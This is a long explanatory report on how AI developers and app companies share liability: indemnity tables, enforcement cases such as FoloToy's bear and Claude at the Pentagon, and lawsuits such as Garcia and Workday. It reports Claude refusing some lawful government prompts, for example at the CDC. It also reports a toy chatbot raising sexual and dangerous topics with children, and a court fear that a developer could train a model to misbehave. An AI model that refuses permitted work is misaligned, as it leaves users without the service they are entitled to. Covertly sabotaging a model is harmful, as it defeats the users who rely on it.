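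The standard indemnities cover intellectual property claims but not physical or psychological harm. Anthropic covers claims that a customer's paid use of its models, or the models' outputs, violates someone's intellectual property rights. OpenAI makes a similar promise about outputs. Google Cloud says its indemnity covers claims "like copyright infringement", whether they arise from the output or from the data Google used in training. These indemnities could apply if a novelist claims that a chatbot copied her book, but not if a father claims that a chatbot encouraged his son to hurt himself.

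Even the copyright promise has exceptions. OpenAI withdraws it if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant safety features. This exception gives app companies a contractual reason to keep OpenAI's filters on, but it puts only their protection against copyright claims at risk. OpenAI also excludes test versions and Prompt-to-Voice. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from a customer's changes to the output, or from combining it with other companies' technology, as many apps do. Google's protection for generated output covers only paid use, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

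A customer that gets a model through a cloud platform needs to check which company has made commitments to it. Google Cloud's platform offers more than 200 models from Google and its partners, but the foundation models listed under its extra AI indemnity are all Google's own. For a partner's model, the customer has to rely on whatever protection the partner offers. When Anthropic (2024) began offering Claude through Google's cloud, it had customers accept its own terms directly, so they had a contract with Anthropic as well as with Google.

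Customers promise the developers more than they get in return. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Google's terms, the customer covers the developer against third-party claims about the customer's application, even if the claim involves no breach of the usage policy. For a companion app, these claims seem to include a lawsuit by an injured user.

Anthropic's version looks narrower. The customer covers claims related to inputs, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. But Anthropic could argue that a claim about any harmful reply is related to the input that prompted it.

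The customer would have arguments too. Anthropic loses its protection to the extent that a claim arises from its own violation of the law or wilful misconduct. Google's terms remove an indemnity to the extent that the allegation arises from combining the indemnifying company's technology with someone else's materials. An app company could argue that this exclusion covers an injury caused by Gemini inside its app. Google would no doubt reply that this reading leaves almost nothing of the customer's promise to indemnify it. A company that wants to know who will pay for an injury shouldn't rely on either reading.

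The table compares the main terms. OpenAI's column is based on the May 2025 agreement, except for the intellectual property indemnity, which comes from the November 2026 terms.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | Services match the documentation | None; "as is" | None beyond general legal compliance |
| Developer covers the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
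| Customer covers the developer | Claims about its application or content, or from a breach of the agreement | Claims related to inputs, or from a breach of the usage rules | Claims about its application or data, or from a breach of the usage rules |
| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees; $5,000 for free services |
| Does the limit apply to indemnities? | No | No | No |
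| Duty to report harm done by the model | None | None | None |
| Suspension for breaking the rules | Yes, with reasonable efforts to give notice | Yes, with reasonable efforts to give notice | Usually after 24 hours to correct the breach |

### A $5 million judgment

A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. All three developers set it at the fees the customer paid over twelve months, and ConductAtlas gives the same limit in its summary of OpenAI's 2026 agreement. The cap applies to both parties but not to their indemnities, which are unlimited promises to cover certain losses of the other party. The developer's indemnity concerns intellectual property, while the customer's may cover injuries.

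Suppose an app company pays a developer $50,000 a year. The app injures a user, who sues and wins $5 million. We ignore legal costs and insurance, and assume at first that both companies can pay.

If the court orders only the app company to pay, the app company owes the user $5 million. The developer hasn't promised to cover injuries, so to recover any of that money from it, the app company would have to show that the developer broke the contract. Even if the app company succeeds, the cap limits its recovery to $50,000 (1% of the award), and it pays the other $4.95 million itself. It may well recover nothing, because a developer that supplied the model "as is" has made few promises that it could break.

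If the court orders only the developer to pay, the developer owes the full $5 million, because the user never agreed to the cap. If the app company's indemnity covers the claim, the developer can then recover the whole amount from the app company, which would be paying a hundred years' worth of fees for a fault that may have been in the model.

| Who the court orders to pay | What the contract provides | App company's final share | Developer's final share |
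|---|---|---|---|
| App company | No indemnity for injuries; developer broke no promise | $5 million | Nothing |
| App company | No indemnity for injuries; developer broke a promise | $4.95 million | $50,000 |
| App company | Developer covers injuries without a limit | Nothing | $5 million |
| Developer | No indemnity for injuries; app company broke no promise | Nothing | $5 million |
| Developer | App company covers claims about its app | $5 million | Nothing |

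An app company would want the terms in the third row, but it would have to negotiate for them. The two companies might settle on something in between. If the developer agreed to cover injuries up to $1 million, the app company would bear $4 million.

A court might also divide the blame, for example by holding the app company responsible for $3 million and the developer for $2 million. Without an indemnity, each would pay its own share. If the app company had indemnified the developer, the developer could pass its $2 million on to the app company, which would then pay the full $5 million even though the court had found the developer partly at fault.

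Now suppose that the app company has only $500,000. If it alone is liable, the user gets at most $500,000 and the other $4.5 million goes unpaid. If the developer is liable, the user can collect in full, but the developer recovers only $500,000 from the app company. An indemnity is worth only what the company giving it can pay, so a developer with thousands of small customers can't rely on their indemnities to cover a large injury. That gives the developer some reason to care about safety whatever the contract provides.

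The exceptions to the caps differ by company. OpenAI's May 2025 cap didn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so an app company that could prove either might recover more than the cap. Google's doesn't limit liability for fraud. Anthropic lists only indemnities as an exception, and its cap covers negligence and product liability claims. All three companies limit liability only as far as the law permits.

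### The injured person is outside the contract

The developer and the app company can decide by contract how to share a loss, but they can't reduce what either owes to someone who didn't agree to the contract. The clearest example is a bystander who hasn't accepted anyone's terms, such as the classmate who received the threats.

Most of the app's own users have accepted the app company's terms, which may contain another liability cap or require users to take disputes to private arbitration. A court might enforce such terms against an adult, but consumer law often restricts them, and a minor can often get out of a contract altogether. These terms are also separate from the contract between the developer and the app company, so users who accept them haven't accepted the liability cap those two companies negotiated.

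A disadvantage of being outside the contract is that an injured user can't normally sue the app company for breaking its promise to Google to follow the usage policy. Google Cloud's agreement gives no benefits to third parties unless it expressly provides otherwise. Only Google can enforce the promise, and it may choose not to for fear of losing the customer. The user would instead need to sue under general liability law, where the broken promise might still be useful evidence of carelessness.

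### How typical are these terms?

The most often repeated figures about AI contracts come from TermScout, a contract analysis company, and a March 2025 article from CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal technology. According to these figures, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% of contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation.

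These percentages count vendors or contracts, so a small startup can affect them as much as OpenAI does. They also depend on which contracts TermScout had collected, and they are too old to describe the December 2026 market. They suggest that the large developers are unusually generous about copyright, since all three offer an indemnity that two-thirds of vendors did not. A company that buys an AI product from a smaller vendor can probably expect less protection.

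Many of those vendors are themselves customers of a larger developer. The law firm A&O Shearman calls this position the "squeezed middle" in *AI and accountability* (2025). A hospital might insist that the maker of a medical chatbot cover every claim by an injured patient. The maker asks the larger developer for the same promise but is offered the standard terms, which cover copyright claims. The maker must then turn down the hospital or carry the risk itself.

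To meet its own legal obligations, the hospital may also want test results and technical help that the chatbot's maker can't supply without the developer. The EU AI Act requires written agreements on such assistance for some high-risk systems, and A&O Shearman report that companies negotiate heavily over it. A small company has little leverage in these negotiations.

### Terms that companies negotiate for themselves

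Microsoft has far more leverage with OpenAI than an ordinary customer does. On 28 October 2025, the two companies jointly announced that they had extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The rights now also cover, "with appropriate safety guardrails", models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

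Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is one of the few major licences that publicly make safety a condition of access to later models. But the announcement didn't define the required guardrails. An independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, but nobody was publicly given the job of deciding whether the guardrails were good enough. If the full contract is equally vague, the two companies could disagree about whether a very capable model met the condition. Microsoft would want to use the model it had paid for, and OpenAI might have commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back.

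Moonshot AI's licence for its Kimi models contains a much more precise condition, but it concerns attribution. The licences for Kimi K2.5 and the later K3 both require the largest commercial products to display the model's name. Cursor tested this rule when it left Kimi out of its launch post for Composer 2.

The episode didn't settle how strong the clause is. Cursor used Kimi under a commercial partnership, so it may have had separate terms that replaced the public licence. It acknowledged the omission after outsiders had identified the model, apparently more because of public embarrassment than the threat of a lawsuit.

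Attribution has some value for safety. If researchers find a fault in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers can ask whether Composer has it too. But the attribution clause doesn't require a licensee to test the model after retraining it, report harm to Moonshot or install a correction. The clause also applies only to large businesses. A company with 50 million monthly users and $10 million in monthly revenue, half of each threshold, could build its product on Kimi and sell it under its own brand without displaying the model's name.

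## Can a developer see and stop what a licensee does?

A developer can enforce its usage policy only if it learns of a breach and can accept the consequences of acting on it. OpenAI suspended a toymaker within about a day of a consumer group's report on its teddy bear, though the bear was back on sale the following week. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model, and lost the Pentagon's business when it insisted on two limits. Microsoft and OpenAI tried approving releases together, but Microsoft reportedly ran one test without that approval.

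### The teddy bear that came back

FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, sells an AI teddy bear called Kumma under its own brand. OpenAI supplied the model through its API. On 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma had suggested where to find knives and matches and had talked at length about sex. According to Futurism, the bear's default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o when it gave some of its worst replies.

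PIRG's researchers accepted that a child was unlikely to ask follow-up questions as an adult tester would. They were surprised, however, that the bear kept raising new explicit subjects by itself, as CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) recounts. Their tests show that the toy could produce explicit content, though not that any child heard it.

By 14 November, OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy. In a fuller statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, the company cited its ban on endangering or sexualising minors and said "we monitor and enforce" the rules for every developer using the interface. But OpenAI acted only after PIRG's tests, even though the bear's conversations had been passing through OpenAI's servers. One possible reason is that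 a question about where to find matches looks innocent unless the monitoring system can identify that it came from a toy.

FoloToy also stopped selling Kumma, but resumed the following week. It had spent the week on an internal audit and said it had strengthened its moderation and child-safety rules, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. Futurism found two of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the options in the web portal where customers choose which AI powers their bear. Neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. The menu suggests that it had, but FoloToy might also have been getting the models through a reseller.

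The menu also shows how little a suspension can achieve. If OpenAI had permanently cut off FoloToy, FoloToy could have connected the bear to another developer's model and kept selling it. OpenAI can withdraw its model but can't stop shops from selling the toy. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told CNN that removing one product was "far from a systemic fix" while AI toys remained practically unregulated.

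### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

The US military gets Anthropic's model, Claude, through other companies. Since March 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, has used Claude Gov, a national security version, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner is Palantir, whose Maven system helps the military select targets and reportedly ran Claude.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Claude Gov is running, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic has no access to the scores. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

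The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could itself identify a target and launch a strike. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it.

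Anthropic could therefore do little but ask questions, and doing so got it into trouble. One of its executives questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

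The two sides disagree about what the question meant. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that it raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Neither side disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The district court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use.

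*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

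In June 2026, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. Given what the court heard about Anthropic's access, the company couldn't have checked its own records. Even if Claude contributed, the strike would not clearly have broken the usage policy, which banned autonomous killing but did not rule out a model advising a person who then gave the order.

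### The dispute over two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without those two restrictions.

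Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon made the designation formal and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

The Pentagon mainly argues that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). So in the Pentagon's view, the two restrictions protected nobody and gave Anthropic power over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission if it needed an exception. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned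 of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

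The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. To keep its usage policy, Anthropic had to show a court that it could do neither, and so could not enforce the policy. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence. It then argued that Anthropic could secretly train the next version of Claude to misbehave.

Two courts have ruled on the designation, under two different laws. In August 2026 District Judge Rita Lin set aside the version made under a 2010 law. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she held that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting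 Anthropic of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of three judges upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

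The government repeatedly cited one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The D.C. Circuit, however, thought such refusals supported the Pentagon's fear that Claude might not perform when needed. Anthropic's inability to change a model already in use did not resolve that concern, in the court's view, because the Pentagon would eventually need new models.

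The exclusion remains in force and bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

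Other developers have already seen how much two clauses can cost. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the district court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it. Both figures are Anthropic's own, from a lawsuit in which it had a strong reason to stress the harm, but the government did not rebut the revenue estimate.

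### Should a supplier have a veto over a government?

Voters can, at least in principle, replace a president who misuses AI, but they can't replace the chief executive of an AI company such as Anthropic. The majority in the D.C. Circuit case made much the same point when it left the balancing of risks to the president and the Secretary of War. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

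This objection applies most strongly to the phone call Michael described. If officers had to ring a company during an operation to ask for an exception, its executives would be taking part in military decisions without answering to anyone for them. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the earlier operation, but the worry remains because a company that can approve a use can also object to it.

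The usual reply is that the government can buy from another vendor. Axios reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it didn't trust the model. Hegseth himself had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. On that account, Anthropic's veto covered only what the Pentagon did with Claude. Anthropic's terms were also in writing, so the Pentagon knew about them before it signed.

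That reply fails if every supplier imposes the same limit, if the customer depends too much on one model to leave quickly, or if the government punishes suppliers who refuse its demands. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The law would then be the only limit on military use of AI, and Amodei had complained that the law had not caught up on surveillance.

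The reply seems right for limits a customer can read and refuse in advance. It is weaker for limits a developer trains into the model, because the customer may discover them only when the model declines a task. A developer that sells to governments should therefore disclose the refusals it knows about and settle any exceptions before deployment. The government could then make the final decision without having to call the developer. Someone other than the military would still have to check that it kept to the agreed limits, and a court, a congressional committee or an inspector general has a better claim to that job than the developer.

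### When Microsoft and OpenAI shared the decision

Microsoft and OpenAI established processes in 2021 for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models, according to Microsoft's response to the UK's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before someone built it into another product. They used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

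But in 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The account comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam summarises it in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI's lead counsel has disputed allegations in the investigation, according to Windows Central.

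If the account is correct, OpenAI's difficulty was different from Anthropic's. OpenAI knew enough about the test to object, but Microsoft already had the model, owned the search engine and was OpenAI's most important backer. A board with members from both companies could refuse permission, but it couldn't stop either company from going ahead.

The joint board is no longer part of the partnership, and later arrangements bind the two companies less. In December 2023 OpenAI announced an internal Safety Advisory Group to review its models and gave its directors the right to reverse management's safety decisions (ETV Bharat). That process governs OpenAI's own decisions. The main public condition on Microsoft's use of later models is the undefined guardrails in the October 2025 agreement.

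### What enforcement takes

The three cases differ in what the developer could see, whether it could withdraw the model, how much it needed the customer, and whether outsiders could test the product.

| | FoloToy's bear | Claude at the Pentagon | GPT-4 in Bing, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the developer see the use? | Yes, the conversations passed through its servers | No | It knew enough to advise against the test |
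| Could it withdraw the model? | Yes, at once | It could withhold new versions, but not switch off a running one | Doubtful, since Microsoft already had the model |
| Could it afford to lose the customer? | Easily | Only at great cost | Hardly |
| Could outsiders test the product? | Yes, anyone could buy one | No, only the Pentagon and its suppliers | No, users didn't know which model they had |

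Seeing a customer's traffic helps a developer only if it understands what it sees. OpenAI had Kumma's conversations, but it was PIRG that found the problem, by testing the bear. A developer could improve its chances of finding such problems by asking each customer what the product is and who will use it, and then testing the finished product. It would be reasonable to start with children's products, because there are fewer of them and developers shouldn't rely on complaints from outsiders to learn that a toy talks about sex.

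A developer's ability to withdraw its model at once deters misconduct only if the customer believes the developer would use it. FoloToy was a small customer whose misconduct was embarrassing, so OpenAI lost little by suspending it. Microsoft and the Pentagon could each do more damage to a developer that supplies them than it could do to them. Usage policies are therefore likely to constrain small customers much more than large ones, although a large customer's mistakes can hurt far more people.

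If a customer can easily change suppliers, one developer's refusal may just send the work to a developer with fewer scruples. The Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic held a veto, but it also limits what Anthropic's refusal can prevent. A suspension protects the public only if other developers would also refuse, or if a regulator can act against the product itself.

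Outside testing helped in the toy case because it gave OpenAI evidence and a public reason to act quickly. Outside testing requires a product that anyone can buy, which rules out classified systems, and a tester who knows whose model is inside. PIRG's findings reached OpenAI, which could cut off the toymaker. If a toymaker doesn't disclose its supplier, a tester who finds the same fault can warn parents and complain to the manufacturer, but won't know which developer to contact.

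## When someone is harmed, which company can be sued?

An injured person can usually sue the company whose name is on an AI product. It is harder to sue the developer of the model inside it, especially in the United States. A federal court in Florida let one such claim go forward in 2025, but the companies settled before the plaintiff had to prove it. The European Union's new rules are clearer. For products first supplied from 9 December 2026, the maker of a defective component is liable if the component makes the whole product defective. Being able to sue the developer matters most when the company that sold the product can't pay.

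### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional people. He became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Over the following months he grew withdrawn, quit his basketball team and did worse at school. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's owner, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. This account comes from her complaint, as summarised in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025).

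Garcia's case against Google, which neither sold the app nor put its name on it, relied on the app's history. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google refused to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start their own company. In May 2023 Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Google's licence-and-hire deal with the startup came in August 2024, after Sewell's death, so the claims mainly concerned what Google had done before the deal.

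On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let all but one of Garcia's claims proceed. One of the main disputes was whether the Character.AI app was a product. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, but US courts generally don't apply it to ideas or words. For example, they have refused to treat the contents of *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that users had a constitutional right to receive its replies as speech.

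Conway distinguished the app's design from what its characters said. Garcia had complained that the app didn't check ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that these design choices had made the harmful conversations possible, so the app was a product for claims that arose from those choices. She cited a Florida decision that treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a driver, allegedly distracted by the app, hit someone.

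That distinction is easier to apply to the deployer's safeguards than to the developer's model. An engineer can add an age check without changing the model, but a model's human-sounding style appears only in the words it produces. A developer whose model is inside another company's app could therefore argue that any complaint about the model is a complaint about words.

On the constitutional argument, Conway said only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent Garcia, describes this as a conclusion that chatbot output isn't speech. That goes further than the order, which leaves the defendants free to try again with better arguments.

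### The two routes to a component maker

Under the component-part doctrine, the maker of a part can be liable for harm done by the finished product if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, but the claimant must then show that the integration made the product defective and that this defect caused the harm.

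A model could be a defective part if it tells anyone who asks that doubling their medicine is safe. A developer might also be liable if its model is safe for adults but its engineers helped a toymaker put it in a teddy bear without a filter for sexual content.

Garcia's allegations can be matched to both routes.

| Route | What she had to allege | What she alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Defective part | Google supplied a part | Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and the underlying model was first built there |
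| Defective part | The part was defective | Google's own researchers had found dangers in its models, including that users might read too much meaning into the replies |
| Participation | Google substantially participated in the integration | Google supplied specialised processors and cloud services without which the app could not have existed |
| Participation | The integration made the product defective | The app combined a model that imitated a person with a service open to children |
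| Both | The defect caused the harm | Sewell came to treat the characters as real |

Google replied that Character.AI contained none of its proprietary technology. Conway accepted part of this argument, writing that Google would not have supplied a component if the startup had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. She compared this to a case in which a generic drug maker copied a brand-name drug's label, which didn't make the brand-name company a supplier of the generic. A laboratory that publishes a research paper is therefore probably safe from this claim. Publishing weights is different, because a company that downloads them puts the developer's own work into its product.

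Conway's reasoning on participation is less convincing. She contrasted Google with a car-seat manufacturer whose participation another court had found insufficient, even though it had designed its seats together with a carmaker. Yet that manufacturer seems at least as involved in the product as a cloud company that rents out processors. Conway relied on how much the startup needed Google's services, but a company can depend heavily on a supplier that has no say in its designs. She also did not say which route Garcia had satisfied, though most of her discussion concerns the second.

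OpenAI clearly supplied the model in FoloToy's bear, so a claimant wouldn't have to trace the history of the technology, as Garcia did in the case against Google. But a developer that rents the same model to thousands of customers is more like a company selling a standard part than one helping to design a toy, so a claimant would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. A developer would face more risk under the second route if it fine-tuned a model for one customer or sent engineers to help build the product.

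Google has denied any such role. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Law360 that Google "did not create, design, or manage Character.AI's app or any component part of ..." (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling on component parts "historic".

### Knowing about the harm and helping

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting. This claim required that Character Technologies had committed a wrong, and that Google actually knew about it and substantially helped to commit it. Under Florida law, it isn't enough that a company should have known about the wrong.

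Conway found the allegations of Google's knowledge sufficient because Google employees had researched the dangers of LaMDA, on which Garcia said the startup had built its app. She also found the alleged assistance different from that in a 2023 case, in which the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had helped the terrorist group ISIS by letting its members use the platform like everyone else. Garcia alleged that Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and had adapted them to the startup's needs.

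A developer that rents out a standard model could more easily compare itself to Twitter. It would also often lack actual knowledge of what a customer's product is doing, at least until someone tells it. After PIRG reported the teddy bear's conversations to OpenAI, OpenAI could not have claimed ignorance if it had kept supplying the product unchanged.

### Why Garcia decides less than people say

Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* interprets the ruling as a warning that a court could bring the whole AI supply chain into a lawsuit, including cloud providers and foundation model developers. Slides from George Mason University (2026) quote a Politico writer who called it AI's "Big Tobacco Moment".

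Conway only had to decide whether the claimant could win if her factual allegations were true. The defendants had filed a motion to dismiss, and at that stage the judge must accept plausible allegations and can't weigh the other side's evidence. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the finding on Google's knowledge could have been reversed later in the case by evidence that Google had fixed the problems its researchers found, or that the startup had changed the technology after leaving.

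No higher court reviewed the ruling. A defendant in a US federal court usually can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and Conway denied permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Her order applies Florida law, and other trial courts don't have to follow it.

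The parties then agreed to settle. A filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed the agreement with Character Technologies, both founders and Google, and the defendants also agreed to settle four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported for CNN. The parties had agreed only in principle and still had to finalise the settlements and get court approval, according to Dawn. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings and no published terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Google paid, if anything, or whether it settled because it feared losing or wanted to avoid a trial about a child's death.

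No jury ever decided whether Google had supplied a component, whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. But the ruling shows that a supplier with close ties to a product can't count on having a lawsuit dismissed at the start. That gives claimants some bargaining power, since the next stage requires companies to search their records and hand over internal documents.

### The company with its name on the product

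The company that sells a white-labelled product may have done none of the technical work. Under the apparent-manufacturer doctrine, a company that sells another company's product as its own is treated as the manufacturer. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, included the rule in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law. The usual reasoning is that buyers rely on the brand and may not know who made the product.

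The doctrine suits companies that buy a finished chatbot and add their own logo, as a chain of clinics might. It matters less for Snap or Cursor, because they build the surrounding product and would be manufacturers anyway if courts treat the software as a product. It is uncertain how the Restatement's rule applies to AI models, because it was written for physical goods and states differ in how far they apply it and how they protect sellers who didn't cause a defect. Where the rule applies, the injured person can sue an additional company, and the developer can still be liable.

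A negligence claim avoids the argument over products and services, but the claimant has to show that the company owed her a duty to be careful and was careless. In *Garcia*, the defendants said they had no special relationship with Sewell. Conway agreed that they had never had custody of him, as a hospital does of a patient, but found that they owed a duty because a company that creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions.

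She applied this to the defendants together on the ground that they had released the app to the public, although Google had not. In a later case, a developer could insist that the court consider its actions and control separately from the other defendants'. The type of deal would then matter, because a developer that has handed over the weights can no longer filter replies or cut off access. It might still be negligent if it supplied a model it knew to be dangerous or failed to warn the licensee.

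### When the vendor is the customer's agent

Discrimination law offers another route. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every one rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. The main federal laws against discrimination at work cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

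In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. She wrote that the software, as Mobley described it, did more than apply each employer's rules because it took part in decisions by "recommending some candidates to move forward and rejecting others".

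An agent normally works under someone else's control, but an employer can't see how Workday's software reaches its recommendations. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. The employer can switch off a feature, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Workday replies that recruiters at each company decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent.

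In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to government agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, and in January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang argues that neither change removes the claim's legal basis, because the claim depends on the word "agent" in the statutes and that word's established legal meaning. This seems right, but a higher court could still decide that a software vendor doesn't fit that meaning.

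The case is now mostly about who can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law continue, because Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from California.

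On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to reject larger classes that could include millions of people. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the company's filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the group, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has found that the software discriminated.

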